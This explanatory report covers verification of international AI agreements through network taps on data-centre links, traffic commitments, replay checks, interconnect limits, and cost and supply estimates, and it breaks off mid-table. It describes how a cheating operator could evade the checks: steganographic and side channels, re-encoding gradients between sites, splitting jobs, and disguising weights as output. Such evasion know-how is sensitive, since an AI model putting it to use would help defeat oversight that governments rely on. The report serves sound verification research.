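# Verifying the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster: network taps, covert channels and trust assumptions

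## What the devices are meant to prove, and to whom

An AI data centre houses thousands of specialised chips that train AI models or run them for users, and it exchanges data with the outside world over a limited number of optical fibres. A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on such a link. In the past few years, a small group of researchers has worked out how taps on every link into and out of a cluster (a set of chips that work together as one machine) might let an outsider check what the operator used the chips for. The operator would not have to reveal its models, code or customers' data.

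Suppose that the United States and China agree that certain large clusters will run only approved models, and that each wants proof that the other is complying. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), builds on a case of this kind. A model joins a whitelist after passing a standard set of evaluations, and the rule also covers models that a company uses only internally. A blacklist forbids some uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns, even for approved models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a different agreement, under which monitored chips may run existing models but may not train large new ones.

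Neither state has much reason to take the other's word. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a May 2025 interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether a pause in dangerous AI development was possible, because China might carry on regardless. Inspectors with full access would show whether a state was keeping its word, but they would also see what the operator most wants to hide, above all the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and treats it as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements it examines.

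### Prover, verifier and covert adversary

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover operates the cluster and must show what it did there, and the verifier checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) allows the prover to be a company or a government, and the verifier to be a government body or a third party. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for both kinds of verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects as a third party, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. In the whitelist case, each state is the prover for its own clusters and the verifier for its rival's.

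Cankaya's overview assumes a worst case in which the prover, a government allied with all its domestic companies, wants to break the rules in secret. The verifier is a similar alliance that wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. The prover therefore has reason to distrust any tap that the verifier supplies for its building, while a tap that the prover supplies is of little use to the verifier. Much of the engineering in this field follows from this mutual distrust.

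The designs make the problem easier by assuming that each party is a covert adversary, which cooperates openly and cheats only where it expects to escape detection. Let *p* be the probability of detection, *L* the cheat's loss if caught, and *G* the gain from cheating. Deterrence works when *p* × *L* exceeds *G*, so *p* can be well below 1 if the loss is large enough. The verifier can therefore work from samples. If a fraction *f* of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give about a 96 per cent chance, however much traffic the cluster handles. A thousand checks would give about 63 per cent.

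The assumption has two weaknesses. A failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and a prover who can plausibly blame a malfunction faces a much smaller *C*. Yet a verifier who treats every fault as a breach would soon wreck the agreement with false alarms. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a clear finding of error or malice, but he does not say what the procedure should contain. He also concedes that a state could secretly rehearse an attack on a replica of the equipment and try it on the real system only once it worked reliably.

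### The protocol in four steps

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, describes the procedure in four steps. The other 2026 designs differ in detail but follow the same order.

**Declaration.** The prover states which models, code and data it uses on the cluster. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, the declarations include the weights and training data themselves, so the prover submits them through technology that allows tests on the material without revealing it to the verifier.

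Taps copy the traffic on the network links. A passive tap splits the light in the fibre, which dims the signal but doesn't otherwise change it. An active tap receives the data and retransmits it, so it could also alter it. Designers can place taps at several levels of the network, and the simplest place is the outer edge of the data centre. When a customer sends a question to an approved model, a tap there copies the question and the answer along with file transfers, administrators' logins and other customers' traffic, without separating them.

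**Commitment.** For each batch of traffic, the tap computes a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. The common SHA-256 function, for example, turns a message of any length into 32 bytes. Identical data always produce the same hash, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. In the newer designs, only the hashes go to the verifier. The prover receives a copy of everything sent to the verifier and recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that nothing else left the building. Both parties record when each hash arrived. A timestamped hash is a commitment, meaning that the prover can reveal the data later but can no longer change them. Together, the commitments form a traffic attestation, which is evidence of exactly which data crossed the link and when. The prover keeps the data or the means to reproduce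 them. In Cankaya's overview, it also keeps a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each piece of work.

Later, the verifier picks several hashes, and the prover must supply the data behind them to a sealed computing facility that releases only a verdict. The facility hashes the data again and compares the result with the commitment. It then replays the recorded computation, running the declared model on the recorded question to check whether it produces the recorded answer. After that, it can test whether the model was on the whitelist and whether the use was permitted.

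If the prover cannot produce the data, or produces data that do not match the hash, it has failed outright. A replay that yields a different answer is harder to interpret, since the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. Because the challenge comes some time after the commitment, the scheme detects violations only after they have happened and leaves the response to governments. The delay also lets the verifier re-examine old records with better software, so a cheat would have to guess years ahead what that software might find.

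### Why inputs and outputs could be enough

The case for watching cables is that even secret work requires someone to send the cluster instructions and data, and the results have to reach someone who can use them. If every path between the operator and the chips runs through a tap, both the instructions and the results leave a record. Cankaya therefore concludes in a research note that perfect capture of the traffic at the data centre's edge would in theory make every other tap unnecessary.

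In the whitelist case, a prover that secretly serves a forbidden model must send the model's answers out over a tapped link, which leaves hashes of them. When the verifier challenges one of these hashes, the prover has to present the matching data and account for it as the output of an approved model. A replay with the approved model will almost certainly produce different output, so the prover must either admit to using the forbidden model or fail the challenge.

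Cankaya and colleagues also argue that if replay confirms enough of the declared work, the cluster had neither the time nor the free chips to do anything else. This approach is closer to bookkeeping than to surveillance, and it requires a good estimate of how much work the cluster could have done. The argument is weak when a cluster really is idle for part of the day.

The reasoning about instructions, computation and results is weakest for incoming traffic. Customers' questions are free-form text, images and files, and Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on the hidden instructions that this material might carry. An operator might also leave a program in the cluster's memory before the taps go live. To counter this, Cankaya's overview suggests filling the memory with random data and then checking samples of it, so that no room remains for anything else. A tap at the edge does not observe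 the computation at all. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device does not directly prevent covert work and is meant only to stop its results from leaving the cluster.

So verification depends mostly on the outgoing traffic, and on whether results could leave by a covert channel, which is any route that carries information without the observer noticing. Side channels are covert channels that use a physical property, such as the timing of the data, radio emission, sound or power draw. Steganography, another kind, hides a message inside data that look ordinary. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a text in which the second characters of the words spell out a different message.

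Side channels and steganography call for different defences. Side channels carry data outside the traffic that taps record, so MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) requires taps to intercept all or almost all communication. Steganography works even with complete coverage, because the message is hidden inside the recorded traffic. Replay exposes it only to the extent that the replay is exact. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that exact replay is difficult because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware, the software and the number of requests they process at once. If a verifier accepts small deviations for this reason, a little hidden information can also get through.

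The size of the result also matters, since the weights of a large model may run to a terabyte while the answer to a yes-or-no question is a single bit. Cankaya and colleagues think that trying to block every bit is probably futile. The argument from inputs and outputs is therefore strongest against the theft or secret export of a model and against covert service to many users, and weakest against secret work with a very short answer.

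### Three questions, two of which taps can help with

Baker and colleagues break down the task of proving that a state is keeping an AI agreement into several parts, and later work has adopted their breakdown. Three questions follow from it.

Baker and colleagues' Subgoal 1A is to check that the prover's declarations are true. If the prover reports that a cluster served a certain approved model last month, the verifier needs evidence that this model produced the outputs in question. Commitments and replay address this directly. A power meter, the main alternative among external devices, cannot confirm that the declared computation ran, so *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) has to assume it did. Subgoal 1B is to check that truthfully declared work also complies with the rules. Taps help with that only by establishing which model and which data the verifier should test.

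The taps are mainly meant to address Subgoal 2A, which is to determine whether the declared clusters also do undeclared work. A prover may describe ninety per cent of its activity honestly and omit the rest. Because the taps commit to all the traffic, including any the prover omits, the verifier can challenge a batch that no declaration covers.

A tap cannot help with Subgoal 2B, determining whether undeclared clusters exist, because nobody can install one in a building nobody knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) expects that, as violations require less computing, searching for hidden capacity will become unworkable sooner than monitoring known sites. It reports that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, had located facilities with 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Chip tracking, satellite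 images, informants and intelligence agencies would have to cover the rest.

The gap matters because a rational violator will cheat where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues infer that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the worst-guarded subgoal, so even excellent taps would be nearly worthless if the search for hidden sites were poor. That seems too strong for the largest violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that a violator with a small secret cluster would still prefer to do its large training runs on the monitored clusters, which have most of the computing power. Taps would at least limit such a violator to the computing power it had hidden.

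### From controls on chips to records of traffic

Much of the early work looked for controls inside the chips. Baker and colleagues describe offline licensing, which Kulp and colleagues studied in 2024, as a way to make a chip throttle its own performance unless it periodically receives a signed permission. The first edition of Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which also appeared in 2024, explored many measures, including external network equipment that would cap the flow of data so that a cluster could do some kinds of work and not others. This moved the control from the chip to the cable, but the equipment would limit traffic and not yet record it.

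The record of traffic became the focus in July 2025, when Harack and colleagues proposed what Cankaya and colleagues call "digital perimeters", network hardware and enclosures that commit to all of a cluster's traffic. The checks would happen later, in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. Harack and colleagues chose to work outside the chip largely for practical reasons. New on-chip features would take years to reach enough of the world's hardware, and nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, whereas external devices might need as little as several months of focused effort. In the same month, Baker and colleagues made network taps one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside on-chip features, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Their taps sat mainly between the machines inside a cluster.

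The 2026 designs focus instead on the cluster's outer edge, which carries far less traffic. The most detailed is the Secure Gateway Device, by Cankaya and colleagues. It combines a hashing tap with an active warden, a device that re-sends traffic after overwriting every field that could carry a hidden message. It is still a design on paper, and its inventors say it needs empirical validation.

Opinions differ on how soon any of this could be ready. Cankaya's overview sets a target of deployment within weeks or months, using parts already on the market. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the security features of existing chips are enough to start with commercial models, and that a more complete system will take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Harack's forecast is probably the better guide, because Cankaya's figure is a requirement he set for his own design.

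No treaty or law in force in December 2026 appears to require such devices. The binding rules that Cankaya and colleagues list are the European Union's AI Act, China's interim measures on generative AI and California's SB-53. These rules cover acceptable uses, transparency and testing, but do not require network taps. The international agreements that would call for taps are still proposals, and Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them.

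## Where traffic can be observed in an AI data centre

Traffic volume in an AI data centre rises steeply from the outer edge towards the chips. A server typically holds four or eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI accelerators. A rack holds several servers, and a pod is a group of racks connected by shared switches. A tap placed further in is closer to the computation but harder to build.

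### The networks of a cluster

NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a reference design for cloud providers, has four networks. The front-end network connects the servers to storage and, through edge machines with firewalls, to the outside world. A management network lets administrators configure the equipment. A "scale-out" network links GPUs in different racks, and a "scale-up" network, NVIDIA's NVLink, links the 72 GPUs inside one rack. In the GB200 generation, a tray of four GPUs has 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) of front-end capacity, 1,600 Gb/s for scale-out and 1 Gb/s for management.

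Some clusters are laid out differently. NVIDIA's design for the DGX SuperPOD (2025) includes a separate storage network. The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has two physically separate networks, one for the exchanges between GPUs during training and one for datasets, saved models and management. A verifier would therefore have to trace the cables at each facility. Cankaya points out that physical separation helps, because a wire's position is better evidence of what it carries than the addresses on the data. Slow links also need taps, because a single 1 Gb/s management port could carry all the text that, by Cankaya's estimate, 256 GPUs send to users.

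NVIDIA and Cankaya use "north-south" differently. NVIDIA applies the term to its whole front-end network, although storage is that network's main use, while Cankaya counts storage as east-west traffic. His north-south estimates cover only traffic that enters or leaves the building.

What a tap would record depends on its position and on whether the cluster is training a model or running one for users (inference):

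| Tap position | During training | During inference |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the facility | Training scripts, administrators' commands, imported datasets, exported models | Users' prompts and the model's outputs |
| Storage network | Datasets as the servers read them, checkpoints | Model weights as the servers load them, stored caches |
| Links between accelerators | Gradients, activations | Activations, key-value caches |

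A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. A gradient is the set of weight corrections that the chips compute from a batch of training data. Activations are the intermediate numbers inside a model, and a key-value cache stores the ones that the model reuses as it generates an answer.

Traffic to and from the outside world crosses every level of the network, so a tap at the edge captures all of it. Internal traffic may cross only the lower levels. Taps on all the links between racks capture everything that passes from one rack to another but nothing that stays within a rack.

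Taps soon become impractical as they move closer to the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single chip's links carry terabytes per second. A tap there would have to fit into proprietary connections, or between a chip and memory that share one package. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and use more open standards. Even so, Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap storing all traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, depending on the link.

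*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that the pattern of internal traffic, without its contents, is enough to show what a cluster is doing. Training and inference both spread a model across the chips of a server, so the pattern there may not distinguish them. The number of chips in a job is also a poor guide, since a state that controls all the jobs can break a large one into several that look harmless. An internal tap is therefore useful mostly for the numbers it captures, which the verifier can compare with the declared work.

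At the edge of the data centre, where to observe traffic depends on where it is decrypted. Cankaya and colleagues expect data to reach the building encrypted and place their device just behind the gateway that decrypts it. In an earlier research note, Cankaya says that providers usually remove customers' encryption further out in their own networks, so traffic is often already readable at the building's boundary. Practice probably differs between operators. A device behind the gateway works in both cases, provided no cable bypasses it.

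### How much data crosses the edge

Cankaya's estimate starts from a commercial unit of 32 servers with eight GPUs each (256 GPUs in total), the type xAI used in its Colossus 1 data centre. He takes the speed from figures from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which runs some servers to read prompts and others to write answers. Each writing server produces about 14,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. If 26 of the 32 servers write answers, which matches DeepSeek's ratio, the unit produces about 385,000 tokens per second.

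A token of English text takes up about four bytes, but services that display an answer as the model writes it often wrap each token in a standard message with an identifier, a time and the model's name. In Cankaya's example, the single word "Hello" becomes 228 characters. He rounds this up to 250 bytes:

385,000 tokens/s × 250 bytes × 8 bits ≈ 0.77 Gb/s

The prompts add little traffic. Six reading servers take in about 1.8 megabytes per second, compared with 96 megabytes per second going out. An ordinary 10 Gb/s network card could handle the whole unit's traffic. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs contains about 780 such units, with total traffic of about 600 Gb/s.

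Cankaya and colleagues estimate 40 gigabytes per second for 100,000 GPUs, or 640 Gb/s for 200,000. This agrees with the earlier estimate, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both rest on DeepSeek's figure. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) provides a better check. It reports 22,300 output tokens per second from a server with eight H100 GPUs, which would raise the total for 200,000 GPUs to about 900 Gb/s.

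On newer hardware, the rate could be lower or higher than Cankaya's estimate of 1,500 output tokens per second per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU in May 2026 on a much larger DeepSeek model. The test used eight input tokens for each output token, so if the count includes both, each GPU produced only about 1,100 output tokens per second. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports that 288 GPUs reached "millions of tokens per second" on an older DeepSeek model. If that meant two million, all of them output, 200,000 GPUs would produce about 2.8 terabits per second (Tb/s), between four and five times Cankaya's figure.

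Images would add more traffic. In Cankaya's experiments, a fast image model produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model producing bare text. The estimate already includes the wrapping, which inflates text about sixtyfold, so a cluster that served only images would exceed the estimate by a factor of about five.

Traffic other than answers to users is the larger uncertainty. Cankaya calls his figure the minimum traffic at maximum use and admits that he had no data on what crosses the edge of an AI data centre. Imported datasets, backups and copies of models sent to other sites could all exceed it. He therefore multiplies the estimate by 100 when he works out the cost, which gives 60 Tb/s. That is enough for any plausible growth in text and images, but not for a training run that extends over several buildings.

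The volume of traffic at the edge is modest enough for a tap there to be active. Users already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token, so they would hardly notice a short delay. But an active tap that breaks down would cut the GPUs off from customers, and a unit of 256 GPUs earns roughly $66,000 a day at two dollars per million tokens. Cankaya thinks spare hardware would solve this, since more complex network equipment already runs reliably.

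### Splitting the light

Inside the cluster, an added delay would slow the computation, so a passive tap is the better choice. This is a glass splitter that diverts a fixed share of the light into a second fibre. A 90/10 splitter leaves 90 per cent of the light on the working link and sends 10 per cent to the monitor. The tap needs no power, and because it cannot insert data, it addresses the concern that the verifier might use it to tamper with a training run.

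The link still works only if the loss between the laser and the receiver, measured in decibels (dB), stays within its light budget. A loss of 3 dB halves the light, 10 dB leaves a tenth, and losses along a link add up. The standard for 400G-DR4, a common type of link over single-mode fibre, allows as little as 2.7 dB, depending on how much light the connectors reflect.

Using Cankaya's values for the components, the budget of a 100-metre link with a 90/10 splitter looks like this:

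| Source of loss | Loss |
|---|---|
| Four connectors at 0.35 dB | 1.40 dB |
| 100 metres of fibre | 0.04 dB |
| Light diverted to the monitor | 0.46 dB |
| Imperfections and splices of the splitter | up to 0.30 dB |
| **Total** | **2.20 dB** |

The link has 0.5 dB to spare. A 95/5 splitter leaves about 0.7 dB, and removing two of the connectors adds another 0.7 dB. A 50/50 splitter would make the link fail, since halving the light uses up more than the whole budget. Cankaya concludes that 90/10 and 95/5 splits are both feasible on single-mode fibre, but he classes anything between 0.5 and 1.5 dB as marginal, and all of these cases fall in that range under the stricter allowance. He also cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which the received light varies widely from link to link. Even half a decibel of extra loss would make some of the weakest links fail, and one brief fault can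 interrupt a training job on thousands of GPUs.

The monitor, by contrast, may receive too little light. The laser in such a link emits roughly 1 to 2 milliwatts per channel, so a 90/10 splitter sends the monitor 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. A sensitive receiver that Cankaya found in the literature needs about 0.11 milliwatts, so whether it works depends on the laser's strength. A 95/5 splitter sends the monitor only 0.05 to 0.1 milliwatts. Avalanche photodiodes, a more sensitive type of detector already in commercial use, need about 0.06. The next generation of links is twice as fast, and the best receiver Cankaya found for it needs about 0.33 milliwatts, so the diverted light would probably need an amplifier.

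Three kinds of link are hard to tap this way. The first is multimode fibre, which many operators use for short distances within a pod. Its core is about 50 micrometres wide, against 9 for single-mode fibre. The wide core suits cheap lasers, but it lets light travel by several paths, which blurs fast signals and limits a 400 Gb/s link to about 100 metres. Even without patch panels, the link works only if it keeps 95 per cent of the light. The 5 per cent left for the tap is too weak to read, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength these links use. An operator would have to replace the optics with single-mode ones, which Cankaya estimates would cost about 0.1 per cent of the facility's cost for new equipment and 1 per cent for a full retrofit. The industry is moving to single-mode fibre anyway.

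Google's pods of tensor processing units (TPUs), its own AI chips, send light in both directions through one fibre at the same wavelength. Components called circulators separate the two directions and absorb a good deal of light, and the optical switches that connect the pod absorb some of what remains, so little is left for a splitter. Google could change to ordinary two-fibre optics, but it would then need twice as many optical switches, and it chose the one-fibre design to avoid that.

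Copper links inside a rack cannot be split passively. At the newest speeds, a cable can lose up to 45 dB, leaving about one part in 30,000 of the signal's power, and the receiver needs heavy digital processing to reconstruct the data. Any tap would have to do the same and then send the signal on. Cankaya describes two ways to build one. The maker of the rack's switches could add an output that copies selected traffic, which would add no delay but would require a new chip and the maker's cooperation. Or an engineer could insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up a signal and passes it on. Existing retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay and don't expose the data to an outside device. He expects either option to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

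### Sampling the links between accelerators

The links between a unit of 256 GPUs and other units have a total capacity of about 205 Tb/s, counting both directions. This is more than 250,000 times the 0.77 Gb/s that the unit sends to users. Splitters on all of these links could copy more data than anyone could store. Monitoring only some of the links would not work either, because the prover would use the others.

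Cankaya proposes covering every link but recording only at random moments. The fibres from 256 splitters run to an optical switch, which connects one fibre at a time to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Light from the other fibres is not recorded. The FPGA captures about 0.01 per cent of the total traffic, roughly 20 Gb/s, and the prover cannot know which link it will observe next.

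A verifier can sample transfers, just as it can check only a few thousand hashes. If the system captures one transfer in 10,000, an undeclared job that makes 30,000 transfers has about a 95 per cent chance of having at least one captured. Large training runs would pass that number quickly because they exchange gradients over many links at every step, but a short job could go undetected.

A single capture of the traffic between chips can be enough to identify a computation. Chips exchange tensors, which are large arrays of numbers, and each number in a gradient depends on the model's current weights and on the batch of training data. Changing either one changes numbers throughout the array, and the array is so large that two different computations will practically never produce the same one. A slice of a key-value cache can likewise identify an inference job that involves tens of thousands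 of tokens.

The verifier still has to know which computation to compare. Cankaya would require the prover to label each transfer with the job, the type of tensor, the layer of the model and the training step. These labels add almost nothing to the traffic. A trusted facility then repeats that step from the declared checkpoint and compares the result. A false label would make the comparison fail. Without labels, the facility would have to search all the intermediate numbers of a replay for a match.

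Rounding differences complicate this, since a hash matches only an exact repeat. Cankaya therefore suggests that the taps store the sampled tensors themselves, which would leave confidential data on equipment that the verifier relies on. Encryption could defeat the method. NVIDIA plans to encrypt more of the links between its chips, with keys that even the operator cannot read. Google's, Amazon's and AMD's accelerators do not encrypt their links. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to establish from captured samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

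### What the taps would cost

Tapping traffic at the edge, at Cankaya's inflated figure of 60 Tb/s, requires about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers (the modules that convert between light and electrical signals) at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Colossus 1, with 200,000 GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion according to Epoch AI, so the taps would add just under 0.01 per cent. Similar equipment is already in use at the German stock exchange, where dozens of FPGA taps record trades.

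Storage taps cost more. The research note's main text puts them at 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the facility's cost, but its appendix gives 0.6 to 0.75 per cent for what seems to be the same installation. For a 256-GPU unit worth about $12 million, the appendix lists FPGAs for $15,000 to $30,000 and optical receivers for $20,000 to $30,000. These add up to $35,000 to $60,000, or 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. Retrofitting a storage network that has no single-mode transceivers adds another $40,000, which brings the total to $75,000 to $100,000, or 0.6 to 0.8 per cent. The higher range therefore applies to the retrofit, although the appendix says the opposite.

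Even the lower range may be optimistic. Storage traffic comes in bursts. DeepSeek's file system averages about 3 gigabytes per second and peaks at about 40. Cankaya assumes that 3 Tb/s of processing per unit is enough, because several units can share their FPGAs and the prover will avoid running all its storage links at full speed at once. He allows three to six FPGAs for this. At the rate he uses for the edge, one FPGA for every 400 Gb/s, 3 Tb/s would require eight, and the cost without new transceivers would rise to between 0.5 and 0.6 per cent.

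For links between units, the optical switch costs $10,000 to $15,000 and the FPGA $5,000. Smaller parts bring the total to about $25,000, or 0.2 per cent. Cankaya estimates up to 1.5 per cent for links deeper inside the pod, where the operator may have to replace multimode optics. There is no cost estimate yet for copper links.

| Position | Share of the facility's cost |
|---|---|
| Edge of the facility | under 0.01% |
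| Storage network, suitable optics in place | 0.3–0.5% |
| Storage network, new transceivers | 0.6–0.8% |
| Optical links between accelerators | 0.2–1.5% |

These figures cover only materials, not installation, maintenance, or the guards, cameras and seals that would prevent anyone from laying a cable around the tap. At the edge, those could easily cost more than the electronics.

Money is probably a smaller obstacle than supply. Cankaya counts the components that worldwide coverage would need and says that he bases the count on today's stock of about 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses all AI chips as multiples of NVIDIA's H100. That makes 58,600 units of 256. His totals, however, contain 390,600 optical switches at one per unit, which corresponds to 100 million H100-equivalents, the stock that he expects by 2027. Corrected for 15 million, the demand shrinks to less than a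 sixth:

| Component | 15 million H100-equivalents | 100 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters | 19 million | 125 million |
| Optical switches | 58,600 | 390,600 |
| FPGAs | 0.23–0.41 million | 1.6–2.7 million |
| Transceivers, if every unit needs a retrofit | 37.5 million | 250 million |

Manufacturers made about 10,000 optical switches in 2023, and Cankaya cites a forecast of more than 50,000 a year by 2029. At that rate, the smaller number of switches would take the world's entire output for a little over a year, and the larger number would take nearly eight years. The smaller number of transceivers is about half of the 71 million fast modules projected for 2026, and the larger number is three and a half years' output at that rate. Splitter supply is not a problem, since China Mobile alone plans to buy about 200 million in three years.

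The larger column still matters despite the correction, because a treaty would take time to negotiate and the stock of chips is growing fast. But both columns probably overstate the need, because one new chip counts as several H100s and the number of cables grows more slowly than computing power. Cankaya proposes starting with the edge, adding storage taps within months or a year, and spending several years on the links between accelerators.

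### Racks and pods that can hold a whole training run

Sampling works only on traffic that passes through a splitter, and chip makers are enlarging the part of the network where splitters don't fit. NVLink's speed gives the operator a strong reason to keep traffic inside the rack. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, NVLink is 18 times as fast as a standard scale-out link, which carries 50 gigabytes per second per GPU. Meta's design in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) joins two racks of 36 GPUs into one NVLink group of 72, and NVIDIA has announced a successor, the NVL576, with about 150 terabytes of fast memory in a single rack.

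Cankaya writes that an NVL576 could train what now counts as a frontier model without any traffic leaving the rack. It would have enough memory, but training would be slow. The largest developers now plan for runs on 100,000 GPUs. Even if each of the rack's 576 processors were ten times as fast as one of those GPUs, the same run would take about 17 times as long, so two months would become almost three years. The rack could still easily handle training smaller models, further training of an existing model and a great deal of secret inference.

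TPU pods are the more serious case because they can contain more than 9,000 chips, which makes it easier to believe Cankaya's warning that a complete frontier training run could finish inside one. Taps between pods would record none of that run's traffic, and the links within a pod use two-way optics that leave no spare light for a tap.

A secret run inside a pod still needs training data and produces a model that someone has to save, so Cankaya expects taps at the edge and on the storage network to become more important as racks grow. These taps also have gaps. A storage tap can reveal that a server loaded an undeclared model, but not that it used a declared one for extra work. Baker and colleagues point out that a cluster can generate training data internally and that a model's weights can leave disguised as ordinary output. Storage is also moving into the pod. *Fast and Memory Efficient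 Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes Huawei's CloudMatrix384, in which accelerators, ordinary processors and a shared pool of memory communicate directly over one fast network. A checkpoint could stay in that pool for as long as the power is on, without passing a storage tap.

### Training across several buildings

The largest training runs create the opposite problem, because their internal traffic travels between buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) says that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs "inevitably" spans several buildings, and describes a network that joins them. The links between buildings have 1/2.8 of the capacity of the network's lower layers. In an earlier network, described in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), the corresponding ratio between zones was 1 to 7, so the trend is towards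 more traffic over long distances.

A tap on the cables leaving one such building would have to process far more than prompts and answers. If the building has 25,000 GPUs with 50 gigabytes per second of bandwidth each, and the cables to the other buildings can carry 1/2.8 of the total, their capacity is about 3,600 Tb/s. The building's share of the inference estimate is only 0.075 Tb/s. At Cankaya's prices, enough FPGAs and transceivers to process the full capacity would cost about $53 million, or 4.5 per cent of the cost of the building and its chips. That percentage is nearly 500 times the one he calculates for the edge. The prover also could not keep the underlying data for later checks.

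On a single campus, the parties could draw the boundary around all the buildings and treat the cables between them as internal links. Little traffic would then cross the boundary again, and the gradients would travel between buildings over single-mode fibre, which is needed for distances of more than 100 metres and is well suited to sampling. However, the verifier would have to make sure that nobody adds a path between the buildings or out of the campus, by watching ducts and trenches as well as doors.

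Sites in different cities can't share a perimeter, so each would have its own taps. Gradients sent between them would appear as outgoing data in one site's record and incoming data in the other's. If both taps divide the data in the same way, the hashes match and reveal the connection. A prover could hide this by passing the data through a computer outside both sites that re-encodes it, so that no hashes match, and could then declare a separate, modest job at each site. To find the single large run, the verifier would have to challenge the transfers at both ends and ask what the outgoing numbers were for and where the incoming ones came from.

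## Limiting how much data can pass

The taps described so far copy traffic. A simpler device counts or caps the data that crosses a link without inspecting the content. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed a version called the "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to network with other chips. Later work calls the mechanism an interconnect limit. Its only aim is to let a cluster serve existing models while making it too slow to train a large new one. The verifier doesn't need to see prompts, answers or weights, the operator can encrypt everything that crosses the link, and nobody has to replay the work.

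### Why training needs more traffic than inference

Training a large model usually involves running many copies of it at once, each on its own group of chips with its own share of the data. After every step, the copies exchange gradients so that they all update their weights identically. A model has about as many gradient values as weights, so each exchange is roughly as large as the model. Copies that serve users don't need to exchange data with one another. They receive prompts and send back answers, which are tiny by comparison.

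Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters (weights). At two bytes each, its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. A node, meaning a server or rack that works as one unit, has to send that amount and receive the same amount at each step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is:

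2 × 1.34 TB ÷ 10 s ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes/s

For inference, they assume a rack of 72 GPUs that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes/s

The results round to 10^11 for training and 10^6 for inference, so training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a larger ratio, 1.5 million, for Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 H100s. Training there needs 131 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction, and inference needs 85 kilobytes per second (kB/s). The training figures are nearly the same in both estimates. The ratios differ because *Mechanisms*, the older estimate, assumes about 300 tokens per second per GPU for inference. Faster inference has already lowered the ratio.

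Two bytes per token is also a compact format. With the 250-byte wrapping that Cankaya assumes for traffic at the edge of a data centre, the same rack would send 20 to 180 megabytes per second (MB/s), depending on how many of its tokens are output. A tight cap is therefore practical only if the operator adds the wrapping after the tokens pass through the capped link.

### The 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two rented servers with two A100 GPUs each, joined by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A small program on each server counted the bytes sent and received and reported the counts to a database every 15 seconds.

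The examples of forbidden work were fine-tuning (further training) Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuning a small version of Mixtral, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The permitted work included answering questions with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, running an image generator and a video generator, and training the 8-billion-parameter Llama with a method that needs far less communication.

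| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Llama and Mixtral) | 2–3 GB/s on average |
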